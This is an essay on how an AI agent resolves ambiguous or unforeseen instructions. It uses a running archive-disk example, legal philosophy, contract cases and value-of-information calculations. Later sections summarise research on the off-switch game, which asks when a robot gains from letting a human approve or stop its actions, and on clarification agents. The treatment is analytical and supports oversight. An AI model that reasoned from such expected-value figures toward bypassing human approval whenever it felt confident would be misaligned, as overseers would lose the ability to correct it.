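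This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small study of one game. Reddy and colleagues compared their help only with no help, and their help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. A program that just slowed the spacecraft might also have prevented some crashes, whatever the players believed about gravity. In a simulated test, a method that tried to learn goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first, roughly as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

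Later researchers have tried other ways of supplying the missing assumptions. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians who could visit 24 places. All the places were open, but the pedestrians sometimes believed that one was closed. If a pedestrian usually goes to one café and has recently stopped, the network can use this as evidence that the pedestrian thinks it has closed. The network represents beliefs and desires separately, so a researcher can change one and see how the predicted destination changes. But it learned to separate them because the simulator supplied the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires during training, and Doering and colleagues don't argue that behaviour alone would have been enough.

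In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead assume that a person comparing two short stretches of a robot's path adds up the value of what happens along each one, then adds an estimate of what will follow. That estimate can be wrong, but the model represents it separately, so a false forecast doesn't have to distort the value the model assigns to the goal.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so the two made different choices. The method inferred the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real people may not choose as the model assumes, and few would answer 15,000 questions.

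A smaller finding from the same work is easier to use. When both paths ended in the same square, the estimates of what would follow cancelled out, and the program learned the goal faster. An agent can do something similar by asking about complete outcomes. It could ask the user whether it would be worse to lose the files without anyone having read them or to keep them after a stranger had read two interviews. The answer would not depend on what the user believes about the blue disk. If the agent asked the user to choose between the disks, the user would choose the blue one again.

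## Cases the principal never foresaw

The user who told the agent to move everything to the blue disk had a false belief about that disk. A principal can also have no belief about something that turns out to matter. Suppose the user explains on Friday that "safe" means that the files aren't lost and that nobody outside the project sees them. Leaving the disk in its locked room seems to achieve both. Then on Saturday morning a fire inspector finds dangerous wiring and orders the staff to clear the room by four o'clock.

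The disk is too slow for the agent to copy or encrypt the files in time, so somebody has to carry it elsewhere. A colleague from another project offers to take it home, where it would stay dry but the colleague could read the interviews. The building manager could instead lock it in a basement storeroom that nobody enters but that sometimes floods. The agent knows the user wants to avoid both loss and exposure. It doesn't know which the user would rather risk, and the user has never had to choose.

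### Hart's two handicaps

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attributes such gaps to two connected handicaps of people who make general rules for others to apply later. They can't know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring, which he calls relative ignorance of fact. As a result, they also haven't fully decided what they want, which he calls relative indeterminacy of aim.

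Hart's example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The people who make it are thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they have decided to keep the park peaceful even if that means excluding these. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. The word "vehicle" doesn't clearly include or exclude the toy, and the rule's purpose doesn't help much either, because its makers never considered whether to give up a little peace for the pleasure of children with toy cars. Somebody now has to choose between the two. In Hart's view, that choice makes the original aim more definite and incidentally settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

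In Hart's account, ignorance of future cases comes first. He imagines a world with a finite number of features, where we know all of them and every way they can combine. Rule-makers there could decide every case in advance, and nobody applying a rule would have to make a fresh choice.

Hart also discusses the word "safe", as in a law that requires an industry to provide "safe systems of work". Some systems are plainly safe and others plainly aren't, but most real cases lie in between and involve factors that the legislature couldn't foresee. The legislature may therefore leave a specialist body to specify what counts as safe in each industry, sometimes after an inquiry with arguments on both sides. Hart thinks this body has to reach a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, and that there is no uniquely correct answer for it to find.

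The law of negligence instead asks people to judge for themselves what "due care" requires, and courts correct them afterwards. According to Hart, the law aims to make people take precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping, looking and listening before crossing traffic usually does almost no harm, but it could do a lot if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. We can't say in advance how much we would give up for safety, because we don't know what we will have to give up. The user had the same difficulty on Friday, when they couldn't say how much privacy to trade for protection against flooding because they had no idea anyone would have to make the trade.

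An unforeseen event leaves an intention unsettled only when it forces a choice between things the principal cares about. Hart points out that a rule against killing works well, although people kill each other in very different circumstances, because so few considerations ever outweigh the importance of life. Similarly, the user could have said "never post the interviews publicly" and been confident of still meaning it on Saturday, whatever happened. If the building had a second dry, locked room, the agent could have the disk moved there without wondering what the user wanted.

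So some doubt about meaning exists only because nobody foresaw what would happen. If the user had known about the inspection on Friday, they could have chosen between the colleague and the basement and told the agent. On Saturday, a perfect forecaster might still make the choice unnecessary by reporting that the basement will stay dry. But suppose it reports that the basement will flood and that the colleague will read the interviews. The agent then needs to know which is worse, and the interpreter can only answer that the user never considered it. This is an unsettled intention, meaning that the principal has formed no intention about the case, so there is nothing yet to find out.

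### Asking for a decision

If the agent asks "Did you mean that your colleague could take the disk?", it asks the user to remember a decision they never made. The user could truthfully answer no because they had never considered it, and the agent might then wrongly treat the answer as a ban.

A better message would give the facts and the options: "The fire inspector wants the room cleared by four. Your colleague can take the disk home but could read the files. The manager can lock it in the basement, which has flooded twice this year. Which would you prefer?" This also works if the user did have a plan. The building may have announced the inspection weeks ago, and the user may have arranged something with the manager. If so, the user can say so.

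If asked on Friday whether the colleague could take the disk home, the user would probably have refused, because the locked room was available and seemed better. On Saturday the same user might agree at once. Neither answer would be a mistake, and the user needn't have changed their mind about how much privacy matters. An agent with a record of Friday's refusal should therefore ask again before relying on it.

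Because the user is still deciding, the agent also has more influence over the answer than it would if the user were reporting a settled intention. If it didn't mention the basement, the user would probably choose the colleague. The agent should include the options it ranks lower and say how sure it is about the flooding.

It also has to be careful about how far the answer extends. A user who lets the colleague store the disk for a night hasn't invited the colleague to read the interviews. But using a rigid rule to prevent such questions has its own drawback. Hart describes a vice called formalism, which can involve fixing the meaning of a rule's words so that they apply the same way in every future case. He accepts that this brings certainty, but only by settling questions "in the dark". If the user had written "nobody but me may touch the disk, whatever happens", the instruction would have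 been very clear, but following it would have left the only copy of the archive in a room that workmen were about to empty.

### When the principal cannot be reached

Suppose the user is on a plane until Sunday. The agent still has the user's words and a fair idea of what the user expected to happen. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated these two guides in his work on how judges should read the US Constitution. Whittington's critique of this work, *Dworkin's "Originalism"*, quotes Dworkin's contrast between what lawmakers intended to say and what they "expected or hoped" would follow from saying it.

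The Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In *Bork's Jurisprudence* (1990), Dworkin imagines discovering that its framers expected it to ban the bastinado, which is beating the soles of the feet, but not solitary confinement. He argues that they would still have said that cruel punishments are forbidden, not just the bastinado. If solitary confinement is cruel, what they said covers it, even though they didn't expect it to.

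The course notes *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (Pomona College, 2020) illustrate the distinction with a boss who tells an employee to hire "the best person for the job" and expects this to be his nephew. If someone else is better qualified, the employee can do exactly what the boss said and still surprise him.

In the archive case, the user expected the disk to stay in its room. An agent guided by that expectation might argue with the inspector or leave the disk there until the last minute. What the user said is plainly the better guide here, because it explains why the user wanted the disk in that room.

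But some expectations deserve more respect. Dworkin imagines telling an estate agent to sell his house for the highest price possible but to "do nothing unfair". She thinks bluffing is unfair, and she knows he doesn't. He sincerely believes both that she should do nothing unfair and that bluffing is fair, so she can't decide what to do just by following his convictions. She can't ask which conviction matters more to him either, because he regards one as part of the other and sees no conflict. She could ask how he thinks agents should treat their clients' opinions, but she would then need a reason to follow his answer. Dworkin concludes that she has to rely on her own view of what agents owe their clients.

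When interpreting the Constitution, Dworkin prefers the general principle to the framers' opinions about how it applies. This approach seems harder to justify when an agent works for one living person. A constitution binds millions of people who never shared the framers' opinions, but the archive belongs to the user, who will be back on Monday. If the agent knows that the user doesn't count this colleague as an outsider, it should normally accept that, even if it would have defined "outsider" differently. Agency law similarly gives effect to a meaning that the agent knows the principal intended.

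The agent should therefore ask what each expectation rests on. The user expected the disk to stay in the room because they predicted that nobody would disturb it, and that expectation no longer held once the inspector arrived. The user's opinion about who counts as an outsider shows how they understand their own words, and the inspector's order doesn't change that. The main exception is when other people are affected. If the user promised the interviewees that only the project team would hear the recordings, the interviewees' view of the colleague matters as well as the user's more relaxed one.

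Whittington objects that Dworkin infers too much from abstract language. He argues that showing how broad a principle the authors had in mind takes evidence, not philosophical reasoning about their words. This seems right about the user too. Somebody who types "keep it safe" with a taxi waiting probably isn't asking the agent to work out the true nature of safety. The user's emails about the interviews would be better evidence of what they meant than a dictionary definition of "safe".

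The user may have had no expectation about the remaining choice, between the colleague and the basement. Pomona College's notes describe how the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia handled new cases. To decide whether punishment with an electric cattle prod is cruel in the constitutional sense, he would ask what people in the eighteenth century would have thought of it if they had considered it. The agent can similarly ask itself what the user would choose after hearing about the inspector. If the user has twice refused to show this colleague the interviews, the basement looks better. Without such evidence, the agent still has to choose by four o'clock, but it should tell the user that the decision was its own, so that the user can have the disk moved again on Sunday.

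### Two ships and a postponed coronation

Contract law has separate rules for people who meant different things and for people whose expectations failed. The standard example of a misunderstanding is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), which OpenCasebook's *Reality and Illusion* reprints. The buyers agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyers said they meant the October ship and refused the cotton that came on the December one.

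The seller's lawyer argued that it didn't matter which ship carried the cotton. The buyers' lawyer replied that the two sides had meant different ships and so had never agreed. The judges stopped him before he finished and decided for the buyers without giving reasons. Even a perfect forecast of both voyages would not have shown which ship either side meant.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, adopts this result in section 20. As RVCC's *Real Assent* quotes it, there is no agreement if the parties attach materially different meanings to their words and neither knows or has reason to know what the other means. If one party did know, the law can enforce the other's meaning. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, A offers to sell B "my horse" for $100, and B accepts, knowing that A meant to say "cow". The second Restatement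 treats this as a contract for the sale of the cow, although the first had held that there was no contract.

According to OpenCasebook, it is very unlikely that the confusion over the ships was the buyers' real reason for refusing the cotton. Perhaps the price had fallen. If so, they used doubt about which ship was meant to get out of a purchase they had made on a wrong price forecast.

In the Court of Appeal case *Krell v. Henry* (1903), by contrast, both sides knew which rooms and which days they meant. In June 1902, C. S. Henry saw a notice offering windows in Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall for watching the King's coronation processions. He agreed to pay £75 to use the flat during the day on 26 and 27 June and sent a £25 deposit. The letters that made up the contract didn't mention the coronation. The King then fell seriously ill, the processions did not take place on those days, and Henry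 refused to pay the remaining £50.

Krell's lawyers argued that Henry had accepted the risk of a cancelled procession when he rented the rooms. The court disagreed, holding that both men had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract. Henry's promise to pay was worded generally enough to cover a cancellation, but neither man had that possibility in mind when they made the contract, so Henry didn't owe the £50.

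The surprise in *Krell* was about events, but like the inspector's order, it raised a question about meaning that neither man had settled. The court answered it by asking what the contract was for. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams illustrated a limit with somebody who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day for £10. If the race is cancelled, he thought, the passenger still has to pay, because any other cab would have done as well and the race isn't the foundation of that contract. The agent can similarly ask what the locked room was for. If the user chose it only as a convenient way to protect the files, the instruction still applies after the disk has left.

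The Restatement also treats bad predictions separately. Under section 151, which FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d* cites for its general definition, a mistake is a belief that doesn't match the facts. Varsity Tutors' *Bar Exam (Uniform) • Contracts* explains that these are the facts at the time of the contract, so errors about future events don't count.

Courts can apply this strictly. In *Hailpern v. Dryden* (1964), the Supreme Court of Colorado refused to cancel the purchase of a dry-cleaning business because a mistake must concern an existing fact and not "what the future might bring". The Court of Appeals of Washington (1970) took the same view of people who settle an injury claim and misjudge how a known injury will develop, writing, "Prognosis is not a fact". The Habitat Group's *When Does Mutual Mistake of Fact Justify Rescinding a Lease* describes a 2024 case in which a landlord and a tenant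 both assumed that the city would keep applying the permit rules in force when they signed. The court called this assumption a "mere hope, prediction, or error in judgment" and overturned a verdict that had let the tenant cancel the lease.

By this standard, the user's belief that the blue disk was new was a mistake, but the belief that nobody would disturb the locked room was only a bad prediction. Both are errors about the world, so this legal distinction falls within what an agent would call doubt about outcome. The distinction isn't very firm. OpenCasebook notes that tomorrow's rain may depend entirely on today's conditions, and that courts have treated nearly identical cases sometimes as mistakes about the present and sometimes as failed predictions. It matters more for the agent to distinguish both kinds of error from the misunderstanding in *Raffles*, because only the misunderstanding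 calls for asking what somebody meant.

The legal remedies don't transfer so easily. A court can declare that there was no contract or release people from the rest of it, but somebody still has to move the disk by four o'clock. Section 204 of the Restatement is a closer model. It applies when people have made a contract but left out an essential term. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, explains that the court then supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances, and that it should look to the community's standards of fairness and policy rather than guess what the two sides would probably have agreed.

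That makes sense for a judge deciding between two opponents. An agent with a single principal has more reason to guess what that person would choose. Community standards matter more when the choice affects the interviewees, who never gave the agent instructions.

### Whether general values settle every case

One objection to the idea of an unsettled intention is that the user's values may already imply an answer. On Friday, before anybody had thought of a fire inspector, the user cared about research, privacy and the people in the interviews. Perhaps a sufficiently thoughtful agent could work out the answer from these values without asking the user to decide anything.

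Dworkin made a related objection to Hart's view that judges have discretion in unforeseen cases. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, retells Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment, but the lieutenant's standard still binds him. The sergeant would be much freer if the order were to pick any five men, and Dworkin says theories like Hart's give judges this greater freedom. Shiner defends Hart, arguing that Dworkin can't establish that judges in Hart's theory are free of binding standards, though he thinks some of Hart's own language invites the objection.

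The objection is right about many cases. Nobody needs a new decision from the user to know that the disk shouldn't go into a skip, and Hart also accepts that general standards have plain examples. But people's values seldom include an exact rate of exchange. Suppose the colleague's house carries a 1% chance of losing the files and a 20% chance that the colleague reads them, while the basement carries a 6% chance of loss and no chance of exposure. Let L be how bad it would be to lose the files and E how bad it would be for the colleague to read them. The colleague's house is then the better choice if

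(0.06 − 0.01) × L > 0.20 × E

which means that L has to be more than four times E. A user who cares deeply about both research and privacy might put the ratio at two or at ten. More likely, they have never thought about it and would have to do so before they could answer. Hart makes the same point about protecting people from harm, an aim he calls indeterminate until we test it against possibilities that only experience will bring.

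Predicting what somebody will decide is different from reporting what they have decided. So even if the user would give some answer when asked, a defender of the objection couldn't conclude that the ratio already exists in some form. The user might also choose the colleague if they heard about the floods first and the basement if they heard about the interviewees first, in which case their values on Friday hadn't settled the matter.

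Dworkin himself gives a reason to doubt that general values are enough. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees "equal protection" of the laws. Suppose historians knew everything its framers believed, including that most of them accepted segregated schools and laws that favoured men. Dworkin lists four readings that all fit this evidence. The clause might forbid only the kinds of discrimination the framers expected it to forbid, or it might establish equality for black citizens, equality between all races, or equality for everyone. These readings lead to different conclusions about school segregation and women's rights, and no further fact about the framers' minds would show which is correct.

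Dworkin believes that some of these readings are better than others, but that the people applying the clause have to choose between them and defend their choice. Judges have to do this because the people who wrote the clause are dead, whereas the assistant can ask the user what they meant after their plane lands on Sunday.

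## What a question is worth and what a check is worth

A user who is on a plane until Sunday can't answer a question from an agent that has to act on Saturday. Even an available user has to stop and reply to each message. Checks have drawbacks too, since a full test of an old disk takes hours and might damage it. An agent therefore needs a way to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of asking against those of checking.

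The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do by learning something before it acts. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the calculation in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one uncertain quantity. The offer is worth the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. No experiment can reveal more about that quantity than the clairvoyant would, so this difference is the most that any experiment on it could be worth.

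Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt the calculation to language-model agents. Let V(b) be the expected score of the best action when the agent's beliefs are b. A question q may get various answers y, each with probability p(y), and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing y. The value of asking is then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

and the agent should ask only if this is more than the question costs. The formula works equally well if y is the result of a disk test, so it puts questions and checks on one scale.

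An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Leaving aside what it takes to get the answer, its value can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

### Two cases with the same confidence

Suppose the agent has only two options on Friday night: leave the archive on the old disk, or move it to an outside store. The disk will fail by Monday with probability 0.2, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the agent wants the highest average. (This leaves out the user's risk tolerance.)

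If the user meant "do not lose it", moving the files scores 90 on average and leaving them scores 80. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", moving them scores 0 and leaving them scores 100, even if the disk fails, because nobody can read a failed disk. A real user would probably mind losing the files whichever they meant, but the simpler scores make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Let the two readings be equally likely at first. There are then four possible situations.

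| | Disk will fail | Disk will survive |
|---|---|---|
| **"Do not lose it"** | Probability 0.1. Leaving scores 0, moving 90. | Probability 0.4. Leaving scores 100, moving 90. |
| **"Let nobody outside see it"** | Probability 0.1. Leaving scores 100, moving 0. | Probability 0.4. Leaving scores 100, moving 0. |

Without more information, the averages are

leaving: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 90

moving: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45

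so the agent should leave the archive where it is.

Now suppose the agent asks what the user meant. Half the time the answer is "do not lose it", and the agent moves the archive for an average of 90. Half the time it is "let nobody outside see it", and the agent leaves the archive for 100. The new average is

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95

so asking adds 5.

Suppose instead that the agent doesn't ask but runs a perfect check, which shows whether the disk will last until Monday. If the disk will survive, leaving scores 100. If it will fail, leaving scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, while moving still scores 45. So the agent leaves the archive on a disk that it knows will fail, because moving it would be even worse on average. The overall average is

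0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90

and the check adds nothing.

The same check becomes useful once the agent has asked. If the user meant "do not lose it", the agent can move the archive when the disk will fail and leave it when the disk will survive, which scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = 98 instead of 90. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", the agent leaves the archive anyway and scores 100. The average is

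0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 100 = 99

so the check adds 4 to what the agent gained by asking.

If the only change is that the user has already said "safe" means "do not lose it", moving the archive scores 90 and leaving it scores 80, so the agent should move it. Asking again adds 0, because the agent already knows the answer. The perfect check adds 8, raising the score from 90 to 98.

In both cases the agent's best action has a 90% chance of turning out well. When the meaning is open, leaving goes wrong only if the user meant "do not lose it" and the disk fails, which has a probability of 0.1. When the meaning is settled, moving also has a 0.1 probability of going wrong. An agent that looked only at its confidence would treat the cases alike, although it should ask the user in the first and test the disk in the second.

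Confidence also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal scored 1 point and diagnosing a patient's illness scored 10. A fixed confidence threshold can't suit both, because more questions are worth asking when 10 points are at stake. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, agents that calculated the value of each question scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold the researchers could find. Across four kinds of task and several penalties, these agents matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

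### Why more doubt does not mean more value

It is tempting to ask about whatever is most uncertain, but this can be a mistake. Let m be the probability that the user meant "do not lose it". Leaving scores 100 − 20m on average and moving scores 90m, so the agent should leave the archive unless m is above 10/11, or about 91%. Asking raises the average to 100 − 10m. As long as m is no higher than 10/11, asking therefore adds

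(100 − 10m) − (100 − 20m) = 10m

The question is worth 5 at even odds and 9 when m is 90%, so it is worth nearly twice as much to an agent that is almost sure what the user meant as to one that has no idea. Without asking, the nearly certain agent would still leave the archive on the disk because exposing the interviews would be so bad, and that would probably be the wrong choice.

An agent that scored questions by how much uncertainty they remove would get this backwards. It would also value the disk check equally in both earlier cases, because learning whether the disk will fail removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty each time. But the check is worth nothing when it is unclear what was meant, and 8 points when that is settled.

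Howard's example has the same features. A company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company's best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then win the contract whenever it expects to make a profit. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. The difference is larger in the archive example, where the question alone adds 5, the check alone adds 0, and the two together add 9.

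### Order, delay and imperfect tests

Li and colleagues' program for airline agents evaluates the option of asking the user before the option of looking something up, but the opposite order can be better, depending on how much time, money or effort each takes.

Suppose the meaning is open again, a question costs 6 points because the user is busy, and a perfect disk check costs 1. If the agent checks first, there is an 80% chance of finding that the disk will survive. It can then leave the archive for 100 on either reading, without asking anything. If the disk will fail, the agent asks and averages 95, as before. After costs, this plan scores

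0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 − 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 96.8

If the agent asks first and runs the check only when the user says "do not lose it", it scores 99 − 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 92.5.

An agent that considered only one step at a time would neither ask the question nor run the check. The question adds 5 to the expected value but carries a penalty of 6, and the check alone adds 0 and carries a penalty of 1. The agent would therefore leave the archive where it is, with an expected value of 90. A check that adds nothing on its own can still be the best first step if it often removes the need for a question with a large penalty.

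Waiting for an answer also makes a question less useful. Suppose the user can't reply until Sunday, and the disk has a 10% chance of failing before then, half of its total 20% chance. If the user meant "do not lose it", the archive has a 90% chance of surviving until the answer arrives, and a move then succeeds 90% of the time, for an average score of 81. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", the score is still 100. Asking and waiting therefore averages 90.5, so the question adds 0.5 instead of 5.

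Real checks are also less reliable than a clairvoyant. Take the case where "do not lose it" is settled, and suppose a disk test flags 80% of the disks that will fail and 10% of those that will survive. The agent moves the archive if the test flags the disk, which happens 24% of the time, and leaves it otherwise. The average is

0.24 × 90 + 0.72 × 100 = 93.6

where 0.72 is the chance that the disk passes the test and also survives. The test adds 3.6, less than half of what a perfect one would. If it caught only 50% of failing disks, a disk that passed would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The agent should still move the archive, because a move succeeds 90% of the time. It would take the same action whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

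All of these figures depend on the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that is too sure about the world will undervalue a check that would correct it. Suppose the agent wrongly puts the chance of disk failure at 2%. It then expects 98 from leaving the archive and 99.8 from checking first, so it values a perfect check at 1.8. If checking lowers the score by 2, the agent skips it and leaves the archive on a disk that has a 20% chance of failing. It scores 80 on average when it could have scored 96.

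### Deferring to somebody who may not know

Letting a person approve or stop an action is also a way of getting information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this idea to study whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know how good a particular act would be. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

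Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, which is better than switching off. Now suppose the person knows which value is correct and chooses sensibly. The person allows the act when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

and deferring gains 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for this gain. If U is the value of the act, then

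gain = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

which is min{6, 4} = 4 here. The 6 is the gain over switching off and the 4 is the gain over acting at once, and the smaller one counts because the robot would otherwise have chosen the better of those two. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the act were worth +10 with probability 0.95, deferring would gain only min{9.5, 0.5} = 0.5.

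The result changes if the +10 or −10 depends on something the person can't see either, such as whether a disk will survive until Monday. The person's decision is then unrelated to the act's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning that might strike the robot. If the person allows the act with probability r, waiting is worth 2r, so deferring gains 0 if the person always approves and loses something otherwise. A perfect disk test would let the robot act only when the value is +10, so it would gain the same 4 as deferring to an informed person.

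Most people are somewhere between clairvoyant and clueless. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value is correct, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With the more confident robot, the limit falls to 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

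They attribute a robot's reason to defer to its uncertainty about what the person prefers. But the gain of 4 would be the same if the person knew a fact about the world that the robot didn't. They acknowledge in a footnote that even a robot that knew someone's preferences exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked such a fact. The robot's reason to defer therefore depends on whether the person knows the thing the robot is unsure about. Most principals know what they meant better than the agent does, but they often know less than the agent about what will happen.

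### When each side knows something

The calculation so far assumes that the robot knows nothing the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI system to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

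| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | Works: +3 | Crashes the computer: −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | Fails harmlessly: −1 | Works: +5 |

Everyone knows what the person wants. Suppose the AI always waits for approval. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, since +3 and −5 average −1. A person with version 2.0 should approve, since −1 and +5 average 2. Counting a refusal as 0, the overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

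The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does better. Asking for approval every time makes no use of what the AI knows about the code, though it looks more cautious. When the AI waits only for modern code, the person can infer from the wait that the code is modern.

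It would be better still if the AI could tell the person which kind of code it had. The person could then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Similarly, if the agent only asks for approval to move the archive, the user can't use what the agent has read in the disk's error log.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss, even if it doesn't know everything. With the archive, only the user knows what "safe" meant and only the agent knows about the disk errors, so one of them has to tell the other something.

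Between these extremes, an AI can do best by deferring less when the person has better information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI should consult a person who sees only the first digit of the version number about both kinds of code. If the person sees the full number, the AI should consult them about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. So how often an agent defers is a poor measure of how well it uses what its principal knows. These results assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff, that the person is rational and that there is only one round, so they can't show how often a busy user would want to hear from an agent.

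### An agent that asks only when it pays

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that does include the cost of asking. They call it REVOIR. At each turn, a language model lists several things the user might have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts some questions, simulates how the user would answer each one under each guess, and estimates how good its next action would be after hearing the answer. REVOIR asks the best question if

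V_ask > V_act

where V_ask is the expected score of acting after the answer, minus the cost of the question and the reply, and V_act is the expected score of acting now, also after costs.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on two tasks. CondAmbigQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or one of the remakes. In ADAPT, an assistant prepares meals in a text-based simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first.

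In the kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for types of user it had examples of and 56.0% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained to ask useful questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, though the examples of other users in its instructions helped. Without them, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, still more than the trained model and about as many as an agent that always asked, with roughly one-eleventh as many questions.

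On the factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued answers by how much they reduced uncertainty about the user's intent. With a small language model and the most generous allowance for long messages, that version averaged 9.1 questions and scored 0.536 out of 1 for the quality of its answers. REVOIR averaged 5.6 questions and scored 0.553. The difference in quality is small, but the extra questions brought no visible benefit.

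REVOIR also accounts for users correcting a bad answer without being asked. When the simulated users could do this, REVOIR's average number of questions under the same allowance fell from 5.6 to 2.6, with an average of 1.3 corrections. Acting first works well when the user can fix a mistake with one more message. It would be a poor way to find out what "safe" means if the mistake sends confidential interviews to an outside store, because the user's correction can't undo the disclosure.

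Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked for very few clarifications. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the extra effort to improve their answer to their own interpretation, without considering whether the user meant something else. They tested small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that longer reasoning will make a model ask more sensible questions.

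Language models played the users in both tasks. In a small validation study, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. This is encouraging, but real users could still behave differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that REVOIR looks only one step ahead. It could therefore miss plans in which a step that takes little effort is useful only because of what it allows the agent to do next.

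A more important limit in the archive case is that REVOIR compares asking with acting but doesn't separately estimate what a check would be worth. It tracks several possible intentions but averages over what might happen in the world. Its rule would correctly find that a question adds 5 points when the meaning is open. Once the meaning is settled, it would correctly ask nothing, but it would then move the archive for 90 points and miss the 8 points available from testing the disk.

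### Whether one probability is enough

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, could object that none of this requires two kinds of doubt. The agent can assign a joint probability to each combination of what the user meant and what the disk will do, as in the table of four situations, then choose the action with the highest average score. The result is the same whether a probability is about the user's intent or the disk's behavior.

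This is correct for choosing an action, because the agent needs only the two averages, 90 for leaving and 45 for moving. But as Russell pointed out, averaging over possible objectives is valid only if the agent can't learn more about them.

Conflating the two kinds of uncertainty causes problems when the agent can learn more. In the off-switch example, an act worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 has an average value of 2, whatever the uncertainty is about. But consulting the principal is worth 4 if the principal knows which value is correct, and nothing if only a disk test could reveal it. The agent can't distinguish these cases from the probabilities and scores alone. It also needs to know how each source's answers depend on the facts, which enters Dong and colleagues' formula through p(y) and b_y.

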